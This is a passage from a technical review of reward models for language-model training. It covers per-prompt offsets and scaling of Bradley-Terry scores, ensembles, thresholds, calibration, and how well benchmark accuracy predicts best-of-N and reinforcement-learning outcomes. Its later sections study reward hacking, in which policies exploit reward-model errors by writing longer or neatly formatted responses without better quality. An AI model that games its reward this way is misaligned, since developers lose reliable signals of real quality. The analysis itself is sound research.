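Wang and colleagues compared their sum of transformed helpfulness and harmlessness scores with a weighted sum of the raw scores, using the best of nine weights. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better both in training and in best-of-N with up to 191 samples. The transformation preserves the order of a single reward's scores, so it could not have changed best-of-N for one reward, but it changes the spacing between scores, which can change the order of their sums. The advantage was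 already present close to the starting policy, where the policy exploited the reward models little, so the AND effect probably explains it. The test somewhat favours the method, because the definition of a win is also a logical AND.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several reward models that measure the same property, in the hope that they make different errors. The mean of their scores is a weighted sum, so adding a different constant to each member's scores doesn't change the differences between responses, but a member with three times the scale of another has three times the influence. If the ensemble uses the minimum or the median instead, the offsets must be fixed too.

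Model A scores the three responses 0, 1 and 2, and the earlier model E scores them 0, 2 and 1. The minimum of their scores is 0, 1 and 1, which reflects their disagreement about y2 and y3. If we add 5 to E's scores, the minimum equals A's scores. If we add 5 to A's scores instead, the minimum equals E's scores. In both cases the ensemble reduces to a single model, and an arbitrary offset determines which one. The mean ranks the responses the same way in all three cases.

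Measures of disagreement have the same weakness. Some developers subtract the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean, to penalise responses on which the members disagree. With two members, the result equals the lower score. With more members, an offset between their scores can still make members that agree about every score difference appear to disagree.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the median and minimum of several models' scores are meaningless if each model's scores are shifted by a different amount on each prompt. They therefore add a term to the training loss that penalises (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², which pushes the two scores in each training pair to sum to zero. Models trained on the same pairs then have roughly the same zero point on those prompts. Their zero points may still differ on new prompts, so a developer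 may prefer to subtract each model's average score over a shared sample of responses to the same prompt. Models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, don't have these arbitrary offsets.

For each task and model size, the researchers trained 25 reward models, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each, and built ensembles of five. Ensembles beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. To combine the members' scores, the researchers compared the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. They also tried the minimum, but it did worse overall.

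Fixing the offsets does not help when all the reward models in an ensemble make the same mistake. Policies trained on these ensembles still overused formulaic answer formats when the goal was helpfulness, and wrote summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy. Every member rewarded these habits, so neither averaging the scores nor penalizing disagreement could expose them.

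## When does the absolute value of a score matter?

The absolute value of a score matters when a developer compares it with a fixed number or with scores on other prompts. Both uses depend on each prompt's offset, which Bradley-Terry training cannot determine from preference data alone.

Suppose a developer accepts every response that scores above 2.5. D gives the three responses to the first prompt 5, 6 and 7, so all pass. It gives the same responses to the second prompt 0, 1 and 2, so none pass. If rejected responses go to a human reviewer, the reviewer sees every response to the second prompt and none to the first, not even y1, the worst response. A ranks the responses to each prompt exactly as D does, but none of the six would pass under A.

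A change of scale is easier to correct. B's scores are three times A's on every prompt, so a threshold of 4.5 on B's scores accepts the same responses as a threshold of 1.5 on A's. A developer can correct for any strictly increasing transformation by applying it to the threshold, as long as it is the same for every prompt. No single threshold can correct for an offset or a scale that differs between prompts.

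### Filtering training data

Developers who filter training data often keep a fixed share of the responses instead of setting a threshold. A transformation shared by all prompts then has no effect, but a per-prompt offset still does. Suppose a developer keeps the top third of the responses, which is two of the six. Using A's scores, the developer keeps y3 from both prompts, with an average true reward of 2. Using D's scores, the developer keeps y2 and y3 from the first prompt, with an average of 1.5.

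*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how well real reward models pick out the best responses from a pool that spans many prompts. The pool held four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rate responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Selecting the top-scoring 30% under each of six public reward models gave average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one.

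Each model's shortfall from 3.73 has two parts. Choosing better how many responses to take from each prompt, while keeping the model's order within prompts, would have gained 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts would have gained only another 0.035 to 0.055. Improving pairwise accuracy could therefore recover at most about a tenth of the shortfall. Not all of the rest is recoverable, because each rating came from a single annotator and the upper limit of 3.73 treats errors in the ratings as real quality.

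### Stopping early and dividing samples among prompts

A simple stopping rule is to draw responses until one scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, sampling under A stops only at y3, which takes five draws on average. Under D, the result is the same on the second prompt, but sampling on the first prompt stops after one draw, whatever the response. The average true reward on that prompt falls from 2 to 0.7.

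A rule based on expected gains avoids this problem because the offset cancels, but it still depends on the scale and spacing of the scores. Suppose the best response so far is y2. Under A or D, another draw has a 20% chance of gaining one point, so the expected gain is 0.2. The expected gain is 0.6 under B and 0.38 under C. If the developer draws again only when the expected gain exceeds 0.3 points, sampling stops under A and D but continues under B and C.

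The same choice arises when a developer divides a fixed number of samples among prompts. One rule gives the next sample to the prompt whose best score so far is lowest. Under D, every extra sample would go to the second prompt, because even y3 scores only 2 there, while y1 scores 5 on the first. A rule based on expected gains treats the two prompts alike, but it requires a common scale, since tripling the scores on one prompt makes its gains look three times as large.

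### Average reward as a measure of a policy

When two policies answer the same prompts, a per-prompt offset adds the same amount to both averages, so the difference between them doesn't change. If they answer different prompts, the offsets can determine which average is higher. For example, under D, a policy that always gives the worst response to the first prompt averages 5, while one that always gives the best response to the second prompt averages 2. An average score is therefore almost uninformative without another policy's score on the same prompts.

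Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much this matters in practice by randomly giving each of five small language models one of four sets of prompts and ranking the language models by average score. Over 20 such assignments, the ranking differed from the ranking on all prompts between 0 and 12 times, depending on the reward model. Some of these changes in ranking may reflect real differences in difficulty between the sets. But in the same data, all 17 public reward models gave lower average scores on the longer half of the prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings were nearly the same for both halves.

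### Three things called calibration

Researchers use the word "calibration" for three different properties of a reward model's scores.

| What should match | Changes that do no harm | Changes it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Score differences: σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)) and the share of people who prefer y1 | Per-prompt offset | Any change of scale or spacing |
| Single scores: σ(r(x, y)) and the share of such responses that people find acceptable | None | All four classes |
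| Quantiles: the new score and the probability of beating a fresh response from the reference policy | Any order-preserving transformation per prompt, if made before the conversion | None before the conversion |

Bradley-Terry training is meant to produce calibrated score differences, but these don't help with a threshold. D's differences are exactly as well calibrated as A's. Yet if a developer reads σ(r) as the probability that a response is acceptable, D's scores give a probability of 99% for the worst response to the first prompt and 88% for the best response to the second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states more generally that a single Bradley-Terry score has no probabilistic meaning, and that safety gating and routing (choosing which model should answer a query) need an extra calibration step.

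Quantiles, which InfAlign uses for training, do allow a threshold that means the same on every prompt. All four reward models give y3 a quantile of 0.9, so a threshold of 0.8 accepts only y3 on both prompts. But a quantile only compares a response with the reference policy's other responses to the same prompt. If all the responses are wrong, the least bad one still gets a high quantile. A developer who filters by quantile therefore keeps roughly the same share of responses on every prompt and cannot drop a prompt on which the policy always fails.

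### Expected calibration error

For score differences, the model's confidence in a pair is the probability it gives to the response it scores higher, σ(|r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)|). With n_m of the n pairs in bin m, the expected calibration error (ECE) described earlier is

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |share ranked correctly in bin m − average confidence in bin m|.

A reward model can be accurate but badly calibrated because accuracy depends only on the sign of a score difference, while confidence also depends on its size. Suppose the three pairs in the running example are equally common, and annotators choose with exactly the probabilities A's scores predict. A and B both agree with 78% of the labels. A's average confidence is also 78%, and its ECE is zero. B's average confidence is 97%, so its ECE is 19 percentage points. Dividing B's scores by three would remove the error without changing any rankings.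 Such overconfidence is likely in practice because Bradley-Terry training tends to inflate the scores.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, bins pairs of responses by the predicted probability that the first response wins. It includes every pair twice, the second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed. Without the swap, if a dataset always listed the preferred response first, the first response would win 100% of the time in every bin. A model that is 70% confident about every pair, and right about 70% of them, would then have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 42% instead of zero.

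The formula also works for single scores if confidence is replaced by the predicted probability that a response is acceptable, and accuracy by the share of responses that people accepted. In either form, errors within a bin can cancel, so a model that is overconfident about code and equally underconfident about conversation may have an ECE close to zero.

### Measured calibration

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested an early public reward model on pairs of summaries. They used ten confidence bins, but the confidence in a pair is never below 50%, so only the upper five could contain any pairs. They translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

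| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced the reward model's accuracy more than its confidence. In another test, the researchers inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. As they changed more words, calibration first got worse, then became better than on the original summaries, because confidence had fallen along with accuracy. But the reward model was of little use on summaries this garbled, and the original labels may no longer have applied to them.

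These figures describe one small model from several years ago. *RewardUQ* compared more recent methods for estimating uncertainty and found that the choice of method affects accuracy and calibration less than the reward model's size and the model it starts from do.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured comparability across prompts more directly, by calculating the share of variation in scores that lies between prompts. On HelpSteer2, this share was 34% to 64% for the six reward models and about zero for the human ratings, so most of the between-prompt variation in the models' scores did not match any difference the annotators reported. On the original HelpSteer, the share was 26% for the human ratings, so some prompts did have better responses than others.

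### Ways to fix the offset

#### A reference for each prompt

The simplest method subtracts the score of a reference response, or the average score of several, from every score on the same prompt. In the running example, the reference policy's average score on the first prompt is 0.7 under A and 5.7 under D. After subtraction, the three responses score −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3 under both models, so a single threshold has the same effect for each. The method assumes that the reference responses are equally good on every prompt. If those for a given prompt are all poor, a poor response can still score above zero.

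Relying on this assumption made the selection worse on HelpSteer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each response's score the average score of 12 responses written by two small language models, and again kept the top 30%. The average rating of the kept responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In the worst case, half of the selection changed, and the new responses had an average rating of 2.65, against 3.31 for those they replaced, which gives the drop of 0.5 × (3.31 − 2.65) = 0.33 points. Similar subtraction also reduced how often the kept responses followed instructions on IFEval, a benchmark with automatic checks, and lowered the quality of selected summaries for five of the six models.

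The offsets in the raw scores must therefore have contained useful information, even though Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine them. One reason may be that a reward model combines a separate Bradley-Terry model for every prompt in a single network, as *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes it. A network that has learned to give low scores to factual errors may do so even when every response to a prompt contains one, but nothing in the training guarantees this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained policies on data selected with and without the subtraction and found no difference between them, so the better selection has not yet led to a better language model.

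#### An option to reject everything

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, change the question put to annotators instead. Besides choosing between responses, an annotator can reject them all. If choices follow the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several options, then

r(x, y) = log P(choose y) − log P(reject all).

Rejection has a score of zero, and the probability that people would accept a response with score r is σ(r), so a positive score means they would accept it more often than not. Setting rejection to zero fixes the offset on every prompt, but the standard for acceptance can differ between prompts. A poem and an answer to a medical question that both score 1 are equally likely to be accepted, but may differ in quality.

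The method also depends on the share of rejections in the data. Suppose annotators reject both responses half the time and choose each of them a quarter of the time, and a developer rebalances the data so that all three outcomes are equally common. According to a formula from Rho and Lee, this raises every score by log 2, or 0.69, so a response that people accept 50% of the time appears to have a 67% chance of being accepted.

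A fixed zero makes it possible to stop early or to refuse, but one threshold is not right for every N. When a policy rarely produces an acceptable response, more draws give more chances to find a bad one that the reward model overrates. In Rho and Lee's test with 1,000 film-review prompts, the number of unacceptable responses that best-of-N returned with a positive score rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32. Their remedy raises the threshold τ with N so that

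F(τ)^N = F(0),

where F(t) is the share of responses to hard prompts that score at most t. The best of N responses to a hard prompt then passes no more often than a single response would pass a threshold of zero. In the test, the threshold rose from 0.26 at N = 4 to 0.75 at N = 32.

The method drew up to 32 responses in two batches of 16, stopping after the first batch if its best response passed the threshold. This cut the number of false acceptances to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. With the threshold left at zero, a version designed for speed was over 22% faster on average than plain best-of-N. The test favours the method, because a sentiment classifier simulated the annotators using the same choice model that the method assumes.

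#### A centring penalty during training

A developer can also add a term to the training loss that pulls scores towards zero. Eisenstein and colleagues penalised the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, penalise the square of each score. For a pair with scores s_w and s_l,

s_w² + s_l² = ½(s_w + s_l)² + ½(s_w − s_l)²,

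so their penalty centres the pair and also shrinks the gap between its scores. Hong and colleagues push the sum of the scores in each training batch towards zero. This is a weaker constraint, since an offset of 5 on one prompt and −5 on another cancel out.

Centring each pair's scores on zero amounts to assuming that the average quality of the training responses is the same for every prompt, so even when both responses in a pair are dangerous, the better one scores above zero. As with ensembles, the zero point may also not hold for new prompts.

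Fan and colleagues trained reward models on web text, treating the true continuation of a passage as the preferred response. Training raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 7.7 points with the penalty and 6.4 without it. In best-of-N on grade-school maths, peak accuracy rose by more than 5 points with the penalty and 2.8 without it. Best-of-N ignores per-prompt offsets, so a better zero point can't explain the larger gain in maths. The penalty must have changed the order of the responses, and Fan and colleagues suggest that it removed spurious high scores.

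#### Absolute ratings

If annotators rate each response separately, a reward model can learn to predict the ratings by regression. Squared error depends on the scores' actual values, so the ratings determine their offset, scale and spacing. The method assumes that a rating of 3 means the same thing on every prompt and to every annotator.

Ratings are coarser than comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), which collected both, found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. But reward models trained on the ratings ranked responses no worse than those trained on comparisons. On the original RewardBench, regression on helpfulness scored 93.0, compared with 91.5 for ordinary Bradley-Terry training and 92.7 for a version that gave more weight to strong preferences. Annotators could also mark both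 responses as invalid. These labels could have helped to set a threshold, but the researchers excluded them.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated the effect of each prompt's average rating, which fixes the offset. As with a gold reward, the squared error on one prompt is the variance of the errors plus the squared error in the average score, and only the second term fixes the offset. They trained one set of models on both terms, another on the variance alone, and a third on both terms but with the average ratings shuffled between prompts. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training on both terms with the correct averages raised the rating of the selected 30% of responses by 0.118 points over training on the variance alone and by 0.111 over training with shuffled averages. The variance-only model selected worse responses even though its pairwise accuracy was slightly higher, at 0.761 against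 0.753.

An alternative needs only rough labels, which take less work to collect. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) divides a rating scale into regions for good, normal and bad responses, and trains the model to put most of its probability in the region that matches the response's label. A developer can then set a threshold at the boundary between two regions, if annotators apply the three labels consistently across prompts. The method can also learn from pairs without these labels.

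#### A calibration map fitted afterwards

Finally, a developer can collect some labels of acceptable and unacceptable responses and, without changing the reward model, fit a map such as σ(a · r + b) from a response's score to the probability that it is acceptable. With a positive a, this map is strictly increasing, so it corrects the general level and scale of the scores but never changes the order of two responses. For example, D scores the worst response to the first prompt above the best response to the second, and any such map keeps that order.

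Correcting D requires a map that also uses information about the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted

predicted rating = a + b · (r − μ) + c · μ,

where μ is the average score of the prompt's reference responses. With c = 0, this removes the offset entirely, and with c = b it leaves the order of the raw scores unchanged. On prompts held out from the fitting, the ratings of the selected responses changed by only −0.011 to +0.018 points compared with raw scores. None of the other maps they tried brought a clear improvement either.

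A threshold or map may also fail on new data. A threshold that kept 30% of the responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same threshold kept 46% to 60% for five of the six reward models. This increase would be right if the HelpSteer2 responses were better, and the two datasets do differ in both their responses and their annotators. When the researchers instead set thresholds to limit the share of kept responses rated below 2, that share stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six models. A developer who applies a threshold to new prompts therefore needs new labels to check the quality of the accepted responses, because the acceptance rate can change with either the scores or the responses.

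## Do accuracy rankings predict which reward model works better in use?

Pairwise accuracy and plain best-of-N depend only on the order of the scores on a prompt, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on their scale and spacing. If this difference matters in practice, a benchmark that measures only order should predict a reward model's results in best-of-N better than its results in reinforcement learning. The largest study fits this prediction, but a smaller one doesn't, and other causes could explain much of the gap in how well the benchmark predicts the two.

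The prediction is strongest when researchers train on raw scores with the same β for every reward model. It is weaker with group normalisation, which removes the scale of the scores. It is also weaker without a KL penalty, because the spacing between scores then affects how training proceeds but not the policy it should eventually reach.

### Four studies

*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) and *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) each introduce a benchmark and use reward models scored on it for both best-of-N and PPO. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) and *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compare benchmark scores only with the results of reinforcement learning.

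| Study | Reward models | Scale of the scores | KL penalty | Correlation with best-of-N | Correlation with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-N, 17 for PPO | No normalisation described | β = 0.05 for all | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | No normalisation described | None | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | Group normalisation | None in the main recipe | Not tested | No figure given |
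| Lai and colleagues | Probably 7 | Every reward is +1 or −1 | Same settings for all | Not tested | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The 0.72 is calculated from the results that Malik and colleagues publish for each reward model. The figures for Ma and colleagues are rank correlations, and the others are Pearson correlations. None of the studies tuned β separately for each reward model.

Before these studies, Wen and colleagues asked in 2024 whether accuracy is the right way to evaluate reward models. Frick and colleagues compared their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, with the results of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Lai and colleagues object that DPO uses a fixed set of training data. If the reward model only decides which response in each pair is preferred, the test also can't show whether the scale and spacing of its scores matter,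 because the policy is never trained on them.

### Best-of-N and PPO on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, a reward model gets a point if it scores the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores about 25%. Like Bo5, this measure stays the same if the reward model's scores change but the same response stays on top.

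The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of its score depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored correct answers. Suppose y1 is wrong and y2 and y3 are equally correct. A reward model that scores them 0, 1.9 and 2 passes. C ranks them in the same order but scores them 0, 0.1 and 2, so it fails. The overall score is the plain average of the six domains, so up to a sixth of it depends on spacing.

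For best-of-N, Malik and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, on seven benchmarks covering maths, code, factual questions and instruction following. Across 113 reward models, the average result on these benchmarks correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. RewardBench 2's factuality domain predicted the average best, while Focus, which tests staying on topic, and Ties predicted it less well. They had also tried drawing responses from stronger language models, but these answered so many questions correctly that the choice between responses made less difference.

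For PPO, they started from the same Tulu model and trained it with 17 reward models. Its average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training, and the best reward model raised it to 60.7. The correlations depend heavily on which of the 17 reward models we include:

| Reward models included | RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 14, without three trained on deliberately flipped preferences | 0.66 | −0.72 |
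| 9 that match the policy in lineage and training prompts | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The three reward models with flipped preferences scored between 6 and 42 on the benchmark, and all three were poor in both uses. The positive correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results comes entirely from these three. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to rule out very bad reward models, but among the other models a higher score did not mean a better policy.

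The nine matched reward models give only weak evidence that benchmark scores predict which model works better in use. Their benchmark scores ran from 49.8 to 68.7, but their PPO results all fell between 59.5 and 60.7, so there was little difference to predict. Best-of-N results varied more, from 48.0 to 53.8, and their correlation with benchmark scores was 0.72, but it falls to 0.35 without the reward model that came last on both measures.

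These nine results also suggest that the scale of the scores mattered little here. Malik and colleagues trained the nine reward models for one to three epochs, with learning rates that differed by up to a factor of 20, which probably led to quite different scales. The same β still produced almost equally good policies. Reporting the best checkpoint from each run may have helped, because an earlier checkpoint can still be good if a large scale pushes the policy too far from its starting point.

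### Six reward models for personal preferences

Ma and colleagues found the opposite of what was predicted, with accuracy correlating more strongly with PPO than with best-of-N. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of responses to users' questions. In each pair, the preferred response meets the user's particular needs, listed in a rubric, and the rejected one was designed to avoid them, though people rated both highly for general quality. The score is pairwise accuracy, which depends only on how the reward model orders the two responses.

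The policy was a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and a larger model judged its responses against the rubrics. The two correlations, 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, differ only because two neighbouring reward models swap places in the ranking. If six models were ranked at random, the correlation would be at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

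Ma and colleagues argue that the rankings are robust because they measured each accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per domain, to within about 3 percentage points. But we can't infer from that precision whether another six reward models would give a similar correlation. The measurements also aren't precise enough to settle the ranking, since the third- and fourth-place models had average accuracies of 66.9% and 66.8%.

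The largest mismatch was the smallest InternLM2 reward model, which had the lowest accuracy, 54%, but came second in both best-of-N and PPO. Scale and spacing can't explain this, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, so the theory gives less reason to expect a difference between the two uses. With so few models, the result is too weak to refute the prediction, but it shows that a benchmark that measures only order can be a poor guide to best-of-N.

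### Shared lineage

The scale and spacing of its scores are only one possible reason why a reward model with high accuracy trains a poor policy. Testing the reward model in best-of-N with the same starting policy helps narrow down the cause. If it also does badly there, it ranks responses that matter in the wrong order. If it does well there, the cause may be scale or spacing, or errors on responses that the policy gives only later in training.

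The clearest case of the second kind comes from Malik and colleagues. They trained these three reward models on the same preferences, with the same learning rate and number of epochs, but from different starting models:

| Reward model's starting point | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, as for the policy | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
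| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, another run | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |

The Llama-based reward models were better at choosing between the Tulu model's own initial responses, yet PPO with them barely improved on the starting score of 54.1. Poor ranking of those responses therefore can't explain the small gain. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, and they advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

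The lineages in this test were quite close, since both the Tulu model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base. Malik and colleagues left out reward models that split text into tokens differently from the policy, so they didn't test completely different model families in PPO.

One possible mechanism is self-preference. In a separate test with 977 prompts and responses from eight language models, reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model higher than other reward models did. A policy trained on a Llama-based reward model might therefore gain reward by imitating Llama's style without solving more tasks. This bias would have less effect in best-of-16 sampling, because the Tulu model writes all the responses.

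Differences in score scale could also explain the gap. Malik and colleagues converted scores to ranks in the self-preference test because reward models can have widely different score ranges, but they describe no such adjustment for PPO. They repeated the PPO runs for the mismatched reward models at β = 0.0325, and the gap remained. However, this change in β has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the scores by 1.54, so the result doesn't rule out a larger difference in scale or one in the opposite direction.

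Training can still go well when the policy and reward model start from different models. Wang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter reward model built on Qwen2.5 to train policies that came from Qwen3 base models. The policies gained 18 to 20 points on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. This reward model was much larger than those in the PPO experiments on RewardBench 2, and group normalisation removed the scale of its scores. Either difference could explain why training went better.

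### Test pairs unlike the policy's responses

A reward model can also rank the policy's responses badly even though it ranks the benchmark's responses well. Two of the reward models from Malik and colleagues shared the policy's lineage but were trained only on Skywork, a preference dataset with different prompts from those used in PPO. They scored 66.7 and 65.6 on RewardBench 2, more than most of the matched reward models, but their PPO results were only 57.0 and 58.5. Their best-of-N results were also poor, at 50.0 and 49.2. Best-of-N uses only the order of a reward model's scores, so that order was at least part of the problem.

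The benchmark's average did not show this weakness. The better of the two scored 93.7 on Focus and 88.0 on safety, but only 62.9 on factuality. The best reward model built from the same Tulu model with the Tulu preferences scored 71.3 on Focus, 81.1 on safety and 74.3 on factuality. Factuality was the strongest predictor of best-of-N results, so it would have been a better guide for a developer than the average.

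Wang and colleagues found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made reinforcement learning unstable and sometimes made it collapse, so they took their reinforcement learning prompts from the reward model's preference data. They left out maths prompts because including them lowered the policy's score on a maths competition by 2%.

Even with suitable prompts, the responses change during training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that the policy moves increasingly far from the responses the reward model has seen, so the reward model has to extrapolate. A fixed set of test pairs can at best measure the reward model's accuracy near the start of training. Best-of-N has this problem to a lesser degree because all its responses come from a policy that never changes.

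### Errors that training can exploit

Accuracy measures how often a reward model makes mistakes on a given set of pairs, but training reinforces whatever outputs raise the policy's reward. A rare mistake that is easy to trigger repeatedly can therefore do more harm than many scattered ones.

Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained the same policy with four reward models from the same language-model family. The reward models had 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 respectively on the original RewardBench. The policy trained with the smallest began writing longer responses, and much of its gain on ArenaHard disappeared after correcting for style. With the largest, response length stayed much more stable and the style-corrected result was the best of the four. Differences in score scale don't explain this result, because group normalisation removed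 the scale and there was no KL penalty to balance against the scores.

In this comparison, the reward model with the highest benchmark score also trained the best policy on the style-corrected measure, but Wang and colleagues warn that this doesn't always happen. They found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually trained poor policies, but that above about 90, a higher score did little to predict how helpful the policy would become. They suspect that how easily a policy can exploit the reward model matters more at that level.

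They also found that the smallest reward model needed different training settings. Training stayed stable for 950 steps instead of 350 when they averaged the loss over each response before averaging over the batch, and bounded the normalised rewards. The best ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8, though the style-corrected score rose only from 43.1 to 45.8. In a separate experiment with a different policy, the largest reward model did slightly better without these changes. If researchers give every reward model the same settings, they may be measuring how well each one suits those settings, as they may with a single β.

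The PPO runs of Ma and colleagues may include similar failures. With the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model, best-of-16 raised the policy's average score from 0.14 to 0.18, but PPO lowered it from 0.14 to 0.08, with scores below 0.01 in two of the three domains. With another reward model, PPO gave 0.36 in one domain and 0.02 in another. The runs had no KL penalty to keep the policy near responses that the reward models could score reliably. But PPO can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward model, and these results don't show whether the reward models caused the low scores.

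### Right labels for the wrong reasons

A reward model may prefer the correct response because of a feature that usually accompanies quality, such as neat formatting. This doesn't lower its benchmark accuracy, but a policy trained with it can learn to produce the feature without the quality. Lai and colleagues looked for such cases in generative reward models, which write an explanation before saying which of two responses is better. In their example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but the reason it gives is that the answer has a bulleted list.

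In one experiment, two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. When each was used to train Qwen3-8B with PPO, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but Qwen3-8B's results on other tasks improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

The scale of the rewards can't explain the difference, because the reward during training was always +1 or −1, whichever reward model was used. It was +1 if the reward model rated the policy's response above a fixed reference response, and −1 if it didn't or if the response was too long.

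To check the explanations, Lai and colleagues had another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, write a reference explanation for each pair and judge whether the reward model had identified the same decisive reasons. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the reasons didn't match in 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Each reward model's rationale score was the share of all pairs where it got both the choice and the reasons right. This score correlated with the policy's results after training at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy.

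Much of this contrast depends on the run that collapsed. The table gives the paper's correlations, then the correlations for the six other reward models, calculated from the paper's published results.

| Benchmark | Accuracy: published / without RRM-32B | Rationale score: published / without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 / 0.66 | 0.92 / 0.81 |
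| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.22 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.92 |

There is no good reason to ignore RRM-32B, since a developer would want a warning about a reward model that ruins the policy. But one collapse is weak evidence that accuracy is generally a poor guide. Without RRM-32B, accuracy predicts the results fairly well. The rationale score still does better, but six reward models are too few to be confident of the difference.

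The rationale score also sometimes fails to predict which reward model works better. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to choose correctly, without checking its reasons, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5% but its rationale score fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. The policy trained with this reward model still did slightly better than the one trained with the original, averaging 59.4 against 59.1. The rationale score also depends heavily on Gemini-3-Pro, which both writes the reference explanations and judges whether the reward model's explanations match them. People agreed well with its judgements, but that check covered only 53 examples. A written explanation also doesn't necessarily describe what caused the choice.

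### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

The most direct test would start with one reward model and change only its scores. Researchers could multiply them all by a common factor, multiply them by different factors on different prompts, or change their spacing while preserving their order, as with B and C in the running example. Every version would have the same accuracy and best-of-N results, so any difference after reinforcement learning, beyond chance variation between runs, would come from the change in scores. Razin and colleagues made such a change to create their artificial low-variance reward model. Repeating the training at several values of β would then separate the effect of a common scale from the effects of per-prompt scale and spacing, because changing β can cancel only the common scale.

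This would show how much scale and spacing can matter, but not whether they explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than reinforcement learning results for real reward models. To test that, researchers could train on each reward model's raw scores and again on InfAlign's quantiles, which keep only the order of the scores. If accuracy predicts both kinds of results about equally well when quantiles are used, scale and spacing probably caused the difference. If the difference remains, one of the other explanations must be the cause.

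All the runs would need the same starting policy, prompts and evaluation. Pan and colleagues point out that the choice of algorithm, the data, the quality of value estimates (predictions of future reward) and the way responses are sampled can all affect the apparent quality of a reward function. The distance from the reference policy should match as well. From the formula for best-of-N's weights, its KL divergence from the reference policy when there are no ties is

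log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.84 nats for N = 16. It would therefore be fairer to compare best-of-16 with a trained policy at about the same distance.

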